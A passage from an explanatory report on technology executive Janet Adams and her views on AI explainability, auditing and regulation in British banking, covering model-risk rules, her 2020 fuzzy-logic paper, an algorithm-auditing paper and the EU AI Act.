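# Janet Adams on AI ethics and regulation: a banking risk perspective

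## Janet Adams's banking career and the rules banks work under

Janet Adams is a technology executive who speaks and writes about the ethics and regulation of artificial intelligence. She spent about twenty years in banking, mostly in risk, conduct and technology, and by 2019 she was head of AI in the small-business arm of the British bank TSB. In 2021 she joined SingularityNET, a company that builds a decentralised marketplace for AI, and she is its chief operating officer.

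Adams's public statements address how far people should be able to understand an AI system's decisions, and who should check and control such systems. Banks faced similar questions well before machine learning, because they have long used statistical models to decide who gets a loan and on what terms. Regulators responded with rules about customers, models and personal responsibility, and she worked under those rules for much of her career.

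### Career

In an interview with the journalist Leah Waters, *SingularityNET COO Champions Decentralization to ‘Win the Artificial General Intelligence Race’*, Adams said that she spent half her banking career managing $200 million technology projects across seventy markets and then moved into conduct and regulation. She became global head of conduct at HSBC, a job she said was about "ensuring you serve your customers, not taking advantage of them". A speaker profile on the events site AIIA, from her time at TSB, also lists RBS and Barclays as employers but gives no dates.

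Conference organisers often introduced her simply as TSB's head of AI, but some sources give more specific titles. A June 2019 listing by the Intelligent Automation Network gives her title as "Head of Risk and Controls, Head of AI, SME Banking", where SME stands for small and medium-sized enterprises, and the AIIA profile also places her in TSB Business Banking. Also in June 2019, Informa Tech's *LeadersIn TechXLR8* listed her as head of strategic projects and performance for SMEs. "Head of AI" probably overstates her remit, because she led AI for one division and had other duties there.

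She took a master's degree in AI at the University of Essex between 2017 and 2019. According to the AIIA profile, her dissertation examined the explainability and accountability of AI in banking, and assessed different algorithms for nine uses across retail and wholesale banks. A paper on explainable AI in banks followed in 2020.

The latest dated notice of her present post is an October 2025 announcement of a talk in Washington, in which SingularityNET called her "our COO". Coindar's *SingularityNET to Participate in the Future of Money, Governance, and the Law* (2025) reposted the announcement. She told Waters that she runs everything at the company except research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do. In TechRound's *Founder of the Week* she contrasted a large bank's "clear compliance protocols, defined roles and risk-averse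 culture" with the faster and flatter company she had joined, and described her adjustment as a shift "from governance to innovation".

### What happens when a bank refuses a loan

Suppose a self-employed plumber asks her bank for a personal loan of £12,000. A machine-learning model trained on the bank's past loans puts her chance of default at 8 per cent. The bank lends only when that chance is below 5 per cent, so it turns her down. Most of the past borrowers drew a monthly salary, and those with irregular incomes missed payments more often. The plumber's income is irregular too, but it would cover the repayments comfortably.

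The first risk is conduct risk, the risk that a firm's behaviour harms its customers or the fairness of markets. The plumber has lost a loan she could afford, and staff may be unable to tell her why. A model that approved her for a loan she could not repay would also harm her. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers, is concerned with this kind of case. In *The FCA publishes its expectations of UK financial services firms*, a summary of the regulator's position, the law firm Bird & Bird notes that biased AI risk assessments could shut some customers out of the market altogether. Since 2023 the FCA's Consumer Duty has also required firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, so it is not enough for a bank to avoid misleading the plumber.

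The bank also faces model risk, the risk of loss or harm from a model that is wrong or wrongly used. It has turned away a sound borrower, and the same model may be approving bad ones. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks, set out what it expects of them in a supervisory statement, SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. Adams had left banking by then, but the practices in the statement predate it.

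A bank that follows these rules lists the loan model in an inventory of all the models it uses, and grades it by complexity and importance to decide how much scrutiny it gets. People who had no part in building the model then validate it. In the plumber's case, they would want to know how many self-employed borrowers are in the training data, and how the model scores those who repaid in full. Once the model is in use, the bank monitors it, for instance by comparing predicted defaults with real ones. But the bank has repayment records only for people it lent to, so it can't learn from them that the plumber would have repaid, and it has to look for wrongful refusals in other ways.

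Banks do not always meet these standards. After the PRA held a roundtable on AI models in October 2025, Ireland (2025) reported in *The PRA's AI roundtable* what the regulator had found when reviewing firms against SS1/23. Some firms had a policy of grading every AI model as at least medium in complexity, but recorded such models as low. Boards had approved models without setting any numerical limit on acceptable performance. Some firms monitored models only every six months, although a model can deteriorate faster than that. The PRA also doubted two popular explanation tools, SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each input contributed to a decision. They tend to assume that inputs vary independently, but in lending, income, loan size and debt move together. Ireland gives the example of a loan refused because of high existing debt, where the tool attributes the refusal to low income. A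 bank that passed on this explanation would unknowingly give the customer a false reason. Ireland works for Jaywing, a consultancy that sells reviews of such models, so he has some interest in finding gaps, but he attributes the observations about grading, limits and monitoring to the regulator.

Banks divide the checking among three groups, known as the three lines of defence. In the plumber's case, the lending team is the first line: it uses the model and owns the resulting risks. Risk and compliance staff are the second line, and they set limits and challenge the lending team's choices. Internal auditors are the third line, and they examine whether the other two groups did their jobs. This arrangement is meant to ensure that the people who gain from a model's launch are not the only ones who judge whether it is fit to launch. Banks now explicitly apply it to AI. In March 2026 HSBC, Adams's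 former employer, advertised for a *Global Head of Artificial Intelligence, ERM* (HSBC, 2026) in its enterprise risk management team, to serve as the first line's first point of contact on AI risk.

Finally, a senior manager has to answer for the refusal. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to British banks since 2016, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area and the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it, regulators can act against the manager personally. The executive in charge of personal lending is still responsible when a model makes the decision.

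It is less clear how well this works for systems that learn, as regulators recognised early. In *Managing Machines*, a speech he gave as the Bank of England's head of supervision for UK deposit-takers, James Proudman (2019) asked what "reasonable steps" could mean when a machine's behaviour changes over time. If an off-the-shelf model goes wrong, the fault may lie in the manufacturer's design or in the bank managers' poor understanding of it, and it may take a long time to tell which. Automation also removes a safeguard, he said, because an employee can refuse or report an improper instruction, while a machine can do neither unless somebody has first specified what "right" is. He concluded that more of the burden would fall on boards, and possibly on junior technical staff. He wanted models tested both before and after launch, with controls across all three lines of defence.

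British regulators have since kept to this structure instead of writing a separate rulebook for AI. According to the law firm BCLP's *AI Regulation in Financial Services* (2025), Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the regulator does not intend to "introduce prescriptive AI rules" and relies on the Consumer Duty and the senior-manager rules. Firms like this approach, according to the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026). Discussion still centred on the Consumer Duty after July 2026, when the FCA published the Mills Review, a study of how AI may change retail finance by 2030. In *Embedding Consumer Duty in an AI governance framework*, Manchanda and Lovegrove take the review's forecast of more autonomous AI and ask how firms can still meet the duty. So in 2026 the plumber still relies mainly on rules that apply whether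 a person or a machine turned her down.

### The NextGen Banking talk

Adams gave her best-documented talk as a banker at NextGen Banking London, a one-day AI conference that the financial technology publisher Finextra ran on 16 May 2019. Qwoted's *Next Gen Banking London 2019* confirms the date. Finextra's editors covered the conference in a live blog, *NextGen Banking London 2019* (Finextra, 2019), so readers can tell her keynote from the panel discussion that followed.

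In her keynote, Adams called AI "the new electricity" and said it would be part of every job in banking. She explained how a neural network learns by adjusting numerical weights over hundreds or thousands of rounds, and ranked AI methods in what she called an "IQ stack". She put deep neural networks at the top, the level at which she thought AI beats humans, and older techniques such as fuzzy logic and random forests lower down. Her paper of the following year treated fuzzy logic more favourably. "No one has found deep learning's limit to learn," she said in the keynote. She also connected the integrity and ethics of AI with the "Principles of Business", presumably the FCA's Principles for Businesses, one of which obliges firms to treat customers fairly.

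Jonathan Orritt, a data scientist at Santander, was unconvinced. He said when the panel began that deep learning was "only going to solve 5%" of a bank's problem. He and Adams were talking about different things. Adams had said that nobody had found a limit to how much a network can learn, which is a weaker claim than saying there is none. Orritt was talking about how much of a bank's difficulty is a learning problem at all, and Adams's view on that was close to his. About twenty minutes later she said, "10% of the AI project is AI – the easy bit." She put finding and cleaning the data at another 40 per cent, and "the regulatory risk" at 50 per cent.

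Adams did not say whether her percentages referred to money, time or difficulty, and "regulatory risk" is not strictly a piece of work. The natural reading is that half the effort of an AI project in a bank goes into making sure, and showing, that the system is lawful and fair. If the project behind the model that refused the plumber had a budget of £1 million, Adams's split would put about £100,000 into building the model, £400,000 into assembling and correcting years of loan records, and £500,000 into validation, documentation, legal review, explanations for customers and the approval of the senior manager who will answer for it. A bank that hired only data scientists would have staff for just a tenth of the work. Buying a finished model from a supplier would save less than it seems to, because it would mainly replace the cheapest part of the project. Risk staff would need to be involved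 from the start, because the bank may have to redo the work if they cannot later defend a choice of data or algorithm.

All of this rests on Adams's estimate as a practitioner. She gave round numbers in a panel discussion, without supporting data, and projects must vary a good deal. A model that sorts internal documents, for example, raises few of the questions that a lending model does. Some evidence also points the other way. In March 2019 the Bank of England and the FCA sent a survey on machine learning to more than 200 financial firms, and four fifths replied. On 4 June, less than three weeks after Adams spoke, Proudman said the early results showed that the barriers to deployment seemed to be mostly internal to firms and did not stem from regulation. The main ones included old computer systems, lack of access to enough data, and trouble fitting machine learning into existing processes.

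The finding on data broadly supports Adams's 40 per cent. Her 50 per cent is harder to reconcile with the survey, though not impossible. A firm may spend heavily on compliance without seeing the rules as an obstacle, and it may class validation and sign-off as internal processes. The firms were also replying to their own supervisors, which could have made them less willing to complain about supervision. Still, the survey is a better guide to what held British firms back in 2019 than one speaker's rule of thumb. It suggests that Adams, whose background is in risk and conduct, may have put the regulatory share too high for the industry as a whole.

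Adams also argued that day that banks would gain a strategic advantage from AI only if they educated their staff properly, according to Finextra's write-up, *AI is the new electricity*. Roshan Rohatgi, who led AI work at RBS, agreed and said that projects tended to go from a trial to a pilot and then never reach real use. Adams wanted proper risk frameworks in place as well. She warned that AI could widen the gender pay gap. To counter this, she wanted girls to learn digital skills at school, as she said they did in China, India and Romania, and to have the chance to apply for jobs in data.

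Later in the day, after Adams had left the stage, Jason Maude of Starling Bank argued that people who are refused a loan will not accept that the computer decided, and that banks cannot function without their trust. He thought it would remain possible to explain AI, but that the cost of doing so might one day exceed the benefit. If half of a project already goes on regulatory risk, the cost of explaining an algorithm is a large part of what a bank weighs when choosing one.

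### The "Conduct Framework for AI"

An undated biography on the conference site Mondo.NYC, *Janet Adams*, says she "founded the industry's first Conduct Framework for AI" to steer financial firms towards uses of AI that benefit customers and societies. No such document appears to be public. The closest record is a session at a London conference on 25 June 2019, "Conduct Framework for AI in Financial Services", which the Intelligent Automation Network listed under her name. Its outline covers the difficulties of managing AI risk in banks, the explainability and suitability of different AI tools for specific uses, and "creating a Conduct framework to ensure AI is used appropriately". The organiser, IQPC, lists Alessandro Longo, an AI engineer at TSB, for the same session, so she may not have done the work alone.

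The outline fits her background. Asking whether a tool suits a particular use is close to what a conduct officer asks about a loan or an insurance policy, and she organised her dissertation around the same question. But "creating" could mean that she presented either a finished framework or advice on how to write one, and there is no sign that TSB or any other bank adopted it. The claim that it was the "first" is also hard to check. Singapore's financial regulator had already issued principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency for AI in finance, in a version dated February 2019 that Proudman cites. Because those principles came from a regulator, they do not refute the claim if it means the first framework from a bank, but the biography is the only source for it so far.

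## A 2020 proposal for explainable AI in banks

Adams's most detailed work on explanation is a conference paper she wrote with Hani Hagras, a computer science professor at the University of Essex. In *A Type-2 Fuzzy Logic Approach to Explainable AI for regulatory compliance*, Adams and Hagras (2020) proposed a framework for how explainable a bank's AI should be and tested whether a readable kind of model could compete with a neural network. The paper appeared at FUZZ-IEEE, an international conference on fuzzy systems, in July 2020. It probably grew out of her master's dissertation, which the AIIA profile describes in almost the same words as the paper's full title.

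Explainability is how well people can understand a model's decisions. A local explanation covers one decision, such as a refused loan, while a global explanation covers the model's general behaviour. A model is a black box if users cannot follow how it gets from input to output.

### The proposed framework

Adams and Hagras group a bank's obligations under governance, monitoring, disclosure, human oversight, conduct and societal impact. They propose that, by default, a model making significant decisions about customers should be explainable by design, meaning that people can read the model itself without a second tool to interpret it. They allow exceptions if the bank adds human review and further controls.

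Under this default, a lending team that preferred a black-box model, such as a neural network, would have to justify it and pay for the extra checks, while a team that sorts internal documents could use one freely.

Much of this agrees with what regulators wanted at the time. *Overseeing AI* (2020), the Economist Intelligence Unit's review of 25 reports and articles, came out in the same month and summarises regulatory guidance. Regulators expected banks to bring AI into their existing risk frameworks, with the board ultimately responsible, and to review decisions periodically for fairness. They also wanted banks to explain any AI-driven decision that affects a customer, and to have an expert decide when a model's output falls outside set limits. Andreas Papaetis of the European Banking Authority told the reviewers that the level of explainability should depend on the impact of each use.

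Adams and Hagras asked for more explanation than the regulators' guidance did. One technique in the guidance was to rank a model's inputs by importance, which a bank can do even for a black box. A customer might learn from such a ranking that income mattered most, but not what income was too low, or whether it would have mattered for a smaller loan. The Economist Intelligence Unit's summary also has no separate entries for conduct and societal impact. The framework includes them probably because of Adams's years in conduct. A bank can document a model thoroughly and still use it to sell people loans that harm them.

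The provision for exceptions is less convincing. If a neural network refuses a loan and nobody can tell why, a human reviewer can either reassess the application from the beginning, which removes most of the saving, or accept the model's answer on trust. A bank would do better to apply the strictest check before launch. Prag Sharma of Citi Innovation Labs told the Economist Intelligence Unit that a committee of risk experts and data scientists at Citi, separate from the people who build the models, has to understand all of a model's workings before the bank uses it.

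Adams and Hagras also called for diverse teams, which fits Adams's warning in 2019 that AI could widen the gender pay gap. A diverse team may be quicker to notice, for instance, that a rule favouring unbroken employment counts against women who took time off to have children. But the team may still miss this, so the bank would also need to compare refusal rates between groups.

### How type-2 fuzzy logic works

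The authors' preferred method uses if-then rules written in everyday terms, such as "low income". Conventional logic has trouble with these terms because they have no sharp boundary. In *Towards Human Understandable Explainable AI*, Hagras imagines a lender that counts every income above $100,000 as high. An applicant on $100,001 then has a high income and one on $99,999 has a low income, although the difference is meaningless.

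Type-1 fuzzy logic, the older and simpler form, replaces the threshold with a degree of membership between 0 and 1. An income of $150,000 might be low to degree 0.3 and high to degree 0.7. Hagras reads this as three people in ten calling it low and seven calling it high. The degree measures how well the word fits the income, not the probability that the applicant will default.

But underwriters at different banks may disagree about the degree as well. Type-2 fuzzy logic represents their disagreement as a range, so $150,000 is low to a degree between 0.3 and 0.5. The full version of the method can give some values in that range more weight than others, while the simpler interval version weights them all equally.

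Take an invented example that uses the interval version. A man who earns £24,000 a year applies for a loan of £12,000. The bank's underwriters think £24,000 is "low" to a degree between 0.4 and 0.6, and that the loan is "large for his income" to a degree between 0.7 and 0.8. His repayment record is "good" to a degree between 0.8 and 0.9, and his time in his job is "long" to a degree between 0.3 and 0.5. Two rules apply to him:

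- IF income is low AND the loan is large for the income, THEN the borrower defaults.
- IF the repayment record is good AND time in the job is long, THEN the borrower repays.

A rule "fires" when its conditions hold to some degree. One common way to calculate its strength is to take the weaker of its two conditions, once for the lower ends of the ranges and once for the upper ends. The system then multiplies each result by a weight that reflects how reliable the rule was on past loans.

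| Rule points to | Firing strength | Weight | Weighted strength | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Repayment | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.24 to 0.40 | 0.32 |

The default rule scores slightly higher, so the bank refuses the loan. It can tell the applicant: "Your income is fairly low and the loan is large for it. Your repayment record counted in your favour, but not enough." Staff can also work out what would have changed the decision. If he had asked for £9,000, and the underwriters rated that sum as large only to a degree between 0.3 and 0.5, the midpoint for default would fall to 0.28 and the bank would lend. The two weighted ranges for the original application overlap heavily, so a cautious bank might send it to a person instead of refusing it automatically.

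Real systems learn their rules from data. In *An Interval Type-2 Fuzzy Logic System for the Modeling and Prediction* (2012), Bernardo, Hagras and Tsang had already applied the method to financial data, which they described as sometimes incomplete and almost always noisy. The number of possible rules grows rapidly as inputs increase, and nobody can read a model with thousands of long rules. Hagras addresses this with an evolutionary search, in which the computer generates many candidate sets of rules, keeps those that are both accurate and short, and varies them to produce the next generation. He reports that this can limit each rule to three to six conditions even when the data have thousands of inputs.

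Experts can then add their own rules. In the plumber's case, a lender could write a rule for applicants whose earnings vary but comfortably cover the repayments. This is an advantage over a neural network, because a loan officer can't write such a rule into one.

Parts of the calculation can be hard to follow even when the rules are readable. A small set of rules leaves gaps, so when an applicant matches no rule, Hagras's systems look for similar rules. The stated reason for a refusal may then be a rule that does not quite describe the applicant. Type reduction, the step that turns uncertain ranges into one answer, is also harder to follow than the midpoints in the example suggest. In *Constrained Interval Type-2 Fuzzy Classification Systems for Explainable AI (XAI)*, a paper for the same congress, D'Alterio, Garibaldi and John (2020) treated this step as an obstacle to explanation. They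 proposed a restricted kind of type-2 set that lets users see which rules produced each end of the output range. In two medical case studies, it was as accurate as the ordinary kind.

### The nine use cases

Adams and Hagras compared type-2 fuzzy logic with neural networks and logistic regression on nine banking uses. Logistic regression, a standard method in credit scoring, gives each input a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. In the trading cases, they ran each model ten times. Neural networks and evolutionary searches start from random choices, so the results of a single run can be unusually good or bad.

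They concluded that the fuzzy models were about as accurate as the neural networks or slightly less accurate, and more explainable than both alternatives. They therefore recommended type-2 fuzzy logic for financial services.

One currency-trading result shows what they meant by explainability. A single rule dominated 315 of 1,001 instances. A risk manager could read that rule, ask whether it made economic sense, and know where to look first if losses mounted. The manager would also see that a change in the market could spoil nearly a third of the model's decisions at once. A neural network might depend just as heavily on one pattern without anyone at the bank knowing.

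The accuracy results are less favourable to fuzzy logic than the recommendation suggests. In the trading cases, fuzzy logic led on the whole data set, but neural networks led on the test data. The whole data set includes the examples the models learned from, and a model can score well on those by memorising chance patterns. The test data contain only examples the model has not seen, so they are a better guide to how it would perform on future prices. Fuzzy logic's overall advantage must therefore have come from the training examples. Ten runs make luck a less likely explanation for that advantage, but they do not make training results a better guide to performance on new data.

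A lender has more reason than a trader to accept a small loss of accuracy. A small edge in prediction may be most of a trader's profit, and no customer is waiting for an explanation. In an invented example, a lender makes 10,000 loans a year of £12,000 each, and a readable model lets through one more defaulter per thousand. The ten extra defaults would cost at most £120,000 before interest. If Adams was even roughly right in 2019 that regulatory risk makes up half of an AI project, a model that is easier to validate and defend could save more than that. A larger accuracy gap would reverse this result.

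The explainability scores are weaker evidence than the accuracy scores, because the authors graded the models against their own framework. A framework that gives credit for rules in everyday words will favour a method that produces them. This puts logistic regression at the greatest disadvantage. A credit analyst can read its weights easily, but Hagras judges explainability by what a lay user can understand, and says that only an expert could analyse such a model.

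His standard has some outside support. In Blanding's design studies, users of a mock banking app wanted short written explanations in plain language from models open to inspection, and preferred these to graphics they would have had to learn to read. But a bank could also produce a plain sentence from a small logistic regression, so the finding does not show that fuzzy logic is the best way to get one.

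The authors used public data, which lets other researchers repeat the work but may not resemble the data a bank holds. This is a common problem. Moura, who compared credit models in a master's thesis, used a data set from the LendingClub platform because privacy and governance rules restricted access to real bank records.

Temenos, a Swiss banking software company, supplied the platform for the experiment and employed Hagras. Temenos (2019) announced in July 2019 that it had bought Logical Glue, a company Hagras had co-founded, for £12 million. Logical Glue's patented product used fuzzy logic to make explainable models for lenders. According to his *Curriculum Vitae of Prof. Dr. Hani Hagras* (2025), he became Temenos's chief science officer that month, so he had held the post for a year when the paper appeared.

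Temenos was also promoting explainable AI to banks at the time. It sponsored the Economist Intelligence Unit's review, and its *Banks must resolve explainability and black box risk governance challenges* (2020) announced a webinar with TSB Bank for 23 July, during the week of the conference. Adams and Hagras appeared together in another Temenos webinar, according to the undated page *Insights from Hani Hagras & Janet Adams (TSB Bank)*, which advertises "a model that businesses can trust entirely".

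None of this shows that the results are wrong, but the recommendation needs independent confirmation because an executive of the company that sold the method co-wrote both the comparison and the standard for judging it. The closest independent work is *A Framework for Analyzing Fairness, Accountability, Transparency and Ethics*, in which another group used fuzzy logic to generate verbal explanations and compared transparent and opaque models on real banking data. That group called its results encouraging, which gives some support to the general approach but does not confirm the Adams–Hagras ranking.

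### Explaining a black box afterwards

A bank can also keep its black box and explain each decision afterwards. LIME, one of the two tools that the PRA has questioned, takes a single case, such as a refused application, and makes many slightly altered copies. It records the black box's output for each copy and fits a simple model to those outputs. The simple model shows which inputs mattered for applications close to the original.

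Hagras objects that users cannot tell what counts as "close". An explanation that holds for one applicant may fail for another who looks similar. The researchers behind LIME later developed "anchors", rules that nearly always hold, whatever the other inputs. One such rule is that the model nearly always predicts a salary under $50,000 for someone with no education beyond high school. Hagras thinks these rules still divide variables such as age and income at sharp cutoffs. They also leave out the points in the applicant's favour and don't show what would change the result.

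The usual defence of black boxes is that they predict better. In a July 2019 speech that Adams and Hagras cite, Christopher Woolard of the FCA said that a more interpretable algorithm "may dull the predictive edge of the technology", according to FM Magazine's *Delivering AI ‘explainability’*. He also asked whether an explanation should satisfy an expert, the chief executive or the customer. Adams and Hagras answered the accuracy objection mainly by conceding a small loss of accuracy and arguing that the gain in explainability justified it.

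Hagras has since gone further in an undated interview that cites surveys from 2025. SBS, another banking software company where he is now chief science officer, published the interview. He called the trade-off between intelligence and clarity "a myth", although he had earlier written that transparency "rarely comes for free". He said that recent work had brought explainable models close to black boxes in many fields, including finance, and then made the stronger claim that banks could have "the same precision" with full transparency. He named no study for either claim. The undated blog post *Towards the widespread adoption of explainable AI in Banking*, on the Temenos site, says only that Logical Glue's models were "getting closer" to the accuracy of black boxes. Adams does not appear to have publicly revisited the paper's accuracy results.

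Some evidence still favours complex models. Moura found that ensembles, which combine many small models, beat traditional methods on the LendingClub data. The study is only a master's thesis on one data set, and it did not test type-2 fuzzy logic, but it counts against any general claim that complexity no longer helps. The accuracy lost by using a readable model probably varies with the data and the effort put into building the model.

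In the SBS interview, Hagras compared using LIME and SHAP to "reading smoke signals after the fire". He mainly objected that people cannot add their own knowledge to a black box to make up for gaps or bias in its data. *A Fuzzy Logic-Based Framework for Explainable Machine Learning in Big Data Analytics* (2025) reports that LIME's explanations can be unstable because they depend on the altered copies of the input that it happens to generate, and that SHAP takes a lot of computing power on large data sets. That paper proposes a fuzzy alternative, so its criticism is not neutral. The PRA's doubts about how both tools handle related inputs carry more weight, since a regulator has no competing method to promote.

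Fuzzy logic does not avoid these problems when a bank uses it to explain an opaque model's decisions after the fact. The US patent *Explainable artificial intelligence mechanism* (2025), whose application was filed in October 2019, nine months before the conference, appears to be the one that Hagras lists as joint work with Temenos. The method samples an opaque model's outputs around a particular input, trains a type-2 fuzzy model on them, and uses the fuzzy model to explain the decision. The explanation may be easier to read than LIME's, but it still describes a second model that imitates the first. If the imitation is poor, the customer gets a clear but inaccurate explanation of how the bank made its decision.

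The Institute of International Finance (IIF, 2021), an industry association, reported that many firms preferred inherently explainable models for high-risk uses and thought after-the-fact explanations might suffice elsewhere. It added that firms relying on after-the-fact explanations should have appropriate controls. This position is close to the default that Adams and Hagras had proposed a year earlier. A lender that wants to depart from that default could train a readable model and a black box on the same loans, then compare them on loans made after the training period. If the readable model does nearly as well, the lender has little reason to use the black box.

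## Algorithm audits, the EU AI Act and British financial rules

A lender that runs this comparison is still judging its own model. *Towards algorithm auditing* (Koshiyama, Kazim and colleagues, 2024), which Adams co-wrote, sets out how an outside auditor could check whether an algorithm is safe, lawful and ethical, much as accountants check a company's books.

Royal Society Open Science published the paper in May 2024, three years after Koshiyama, Kazim and colleagues (2021) posted a preprint under almost the same title. Adams is eleventh of the 22 authors. The list of affiliations includes neither TSB nor SingularityNET, and its order suggests that her affiliation was Ainstein AI in London. It is unclear which passages, if any, she wrote, so the paper's views are those of the group.

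The paper forecasts that audits will become compulsory, and its two lead authors have a commercial interest in that happening. According to Holistic AI's *Our Foundation*, Koshiyama and Kazim started that company out of their work at University College London. Holistic AI sells audits in four steps, the last three named after steps in the paper. It also sells bias audits to employers who need them under a New York City law. The OECD's catalogue entry *Holistic AI Governance, Risk and Compliance Platform* traces the criteria in the company's software to a 2021 publication by Koshiyama and colleagues, presumably the preprint. The two men were still running the company together as of September 2026, according to AI Magazine's *Top 10* (2026). Adams has no known connection with the company beyond the paper.

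### The four steps and the four risks

Koshiyama and colleagues divide algorithm auditing into development, assessment, mitigation and assurance. During development, the team builds the system and documents its data, design and purpose. The auditor then assesses how the system behaves. Mitigation means fixing the problems the auditor finds, which usually requires the team to retrain the model and the auditor to test it again. Assurance is a declaration, based on this evidence, that the system meets a stated standard or rule.

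The auditor looks for four kinds of risk. For a bank's loan model they would be roughly these:

- Privacy: an outsider could work out from the model's answers whose loan records it learned from.
- Fairness: the model treats one group of applicants worse than another without good reason.
- Explainability: neither the applicant nor the bank's staff can understand a refusal.
- Robustness: the model predicts badly when the economy changes, or an applicant can trick it by altering a few details.

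*Towards algorithm auditing*, an OECD summary for policymakers, lists a fifth risk, efficacy, which is the risk that a system does its job badly.

Reducing one risk can increase another. Correcting a bias may make a model somewhat less accurate, and a model that is easy to read may also be easy to copy. But a check for one risk can also reveal another. In one of the paper's examples, a mortgage model never receives the applicant's sex. When the analysts measure how much each input matters for men and women separately, they find that income and loan amount matter considerably more for women. Here an explanation tool revealed a fairness problem, although it can't show by itself whether the difference is justified.

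The paper's requirements for explanation are less strict than those in the paper Adams wrote with Hagras. It lists readable models, LIME and SHAP as possible remedies and sets no default, so the choice depends on the firm's circumstances.

### Seven levels of access

How much an auditor can find out depends on what the firm hands over. Koshiyama and colleagues think the usual division into black box and white box is too crude, and propose seven levels of access, each adding to the one before.

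| Level | What the auditor gets | Typical use, according to the paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Process | Checklists and documents, but no access to the model | Sales forecasting |
| 2. Model | The model's answers to made-up inputs | Cyber security |
| 3. Input | The real input data used to build the model | Recruitment |
| 4. Outcome | The real results, such as who repaid | Credit scoring |
| 5. Parameter control | The ability to adjust the model's settings | Facial recognition |
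| 6. Learning goal | The objective the model was trained to meet | Algorithmic trading |
| 7. White box | Everything, including the model's type and design | Self-driving vehicles |

The difference between levels 3 and 4 matters most for lending. Suppose a bank's model assesses 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and in each group 750 would repay a loan and 250 would default. The model is less accurate for women, perhaps because the bank has lent to fewer of them and so has less data.

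| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, of the 750 who would repay | 600 (80%) | 525 (70%) |
| Approved, of the 250 who would default | 25 (10%) | 50 (20%) |
| Approved in total | 625 (62.5%) | 575 (57.5%) |

An auditor with level 3 access can run the model on real applications and compare approval rates for women and men, if the data identify which applicants are women. The gap here is 5 percentage points, or 0.05. In one of the paper's illustrations, a gap of up to 0.1 in either direction is acceptable, so this model would pass.

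Level 4 adds information about repayment. If the auditor knew how everyone would have repaid, the result would look worse, because the model refuses 30 per cent of creditworthy women (225 women) and only 20 per cent of creditworthy men (150 men).

The average odds difference, one of the paper's own formulas, would not show this. It averages the gap between the groups among people who would default and the gap among people who would repay. Here that gives ½ × [(0.20 − 0.10) + (0.70 − 0.80)], which is zero. The model makes more mistakes of both kinds about women, but the gaps have opposite signs and cancel out. An auditor would do better to report the two error rates separately.

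In this example, the bank's repayment records leave out everyone it refused. They would show 25 defaults among 625 men (4 per cent) and 50 among 575 women (8.7 per cent), and an auditor who relied on them might conclude that the bank had been too generous to women. To find the real problem, the auditor would need evidence about the people the bank refused, such as how they repaid other lenders, which Level 4 access to the bank's own data does not provide.

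The scheme has another weakness at level 7, its highest level. Koshiyama and colleagues consider this level more suitable for internal auditors and in-house consultants, since outsiders would need agreements on confidentiality and intellectual property. But they also recommend white-box checks where the risks are medium to high, so the least independent auditors would carry out the most thorough inspections of the most dangerous systems. For example, the paper pairs self-driving vehicles with internal auditing. This matters less in banking, which already has independent validation and outside supervisors.

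### Certificates, insurance and compulsory audits

Koshiyama and colleagues expect two layers of standards. General standards would cover matters such as privacy and fairness in every industry, and sector regulators such as the FCA would add their own. An auditor could then certify a system, or just one aspect of it, such as robustness. Koshiyama and colleagues also imagine certificates for engineers and for a "responsible AI officer", modelled on the data protection officers that many firms already have. Insurers might eventually cover the remaining risk and use audit results to set premiums.

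A certificate's value depends on the standard used in the audit. The authors acknowledge that a system can pass an audit and still break a law the auditor did not consider. For example, a loan model could meet a fairness standard while the bank holds the underlying data unlawfully.

Their forecast that the law will require audits has come true in some places. They cite New York City's Local Law 144, which covers automated hiring tools, and the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms. The Digital Services Act needs only level 1 access, because auditors examine how a platform manages its risks. The authors put the New York law at level 4, which is odd. Holistic AI describes its New York audits as comparing a tool's output between groups, and by the paper's own definitions an auditor can do that at level 3. Because nobody has to find out whether the rejected candidates would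 have done the job well, the law requires a check for unequal selection but not for unequal error, the problem in the loan example. Neither law covers bank lending.

### The objection to labelling whole sectors

The authors are more critical of risk-based regulation, in which rules get stricter as the potential harm from a use of AI increases. They mainly criticise the European Commission's White Paper on AI of February 2020, which they say contains two ideas of risk, one covering sectors such as healthcare, transport and energy, and the other covering uses likely to cause injury, death or serious damage. They think the sectoral idea would stifle innovation. A simple chatbot for booking medical appointments could become too expensive to run just because it is used in healthcare, and developers might avoid medical AI that could save lives.

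This is a fair criticism of sectoral labels but not of the White Paper. With some exceptions, such as recruitment, an application had to be in a risky sector and also have a risky use to count as high-risk. The Commission gave nearly the same example, writing that a flaw in a hospital's appointment-scheduling system would not normally be serious enough to justify legislation.

The objection applies even less to the AI Act, the EU law that followed in 2024. Annex III names eight broad areas, but in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, the European Commission (2026) stresses that only specific uses within them are high-risk, and that the list is exhaustive. Healthcare as a whole is not one of the areas. The list includes systems that decide which emergency callers get help first, but not chatbots that only book appointments. The Commission had already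 proposed a list of uses in 2021, so the paper's complaint was out of date when the paper appeared in 2024. The passage probably survives from the preprint.

The rules became stricter for banks when the EU moved from classifying risk by sector to classifying it by use. The White Paper did not include banking among its examples of risky sectors, but the AI Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use.

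The authors have a better point about unintended consequences, which they say a test based on use can't easily capture. Under the AI Act, a system's class depends on its intended purpose, which the provider defines. Suppose a bank builds a tool to sort customers for marketing, which the draft guidelines treat as outside the credit-scoring category, and lending staff later rely on it. The Commission would treat linked systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision, but somebody first has to notice the link. Koshiyama and colleagues suggest "red teaming", in which testers try to make a system fail, and dashboards that rate its performance green, amber or red. Both could catch problems that nobody foresaw when classifying the system.

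### What the AI Act asks of a credit-scoring system

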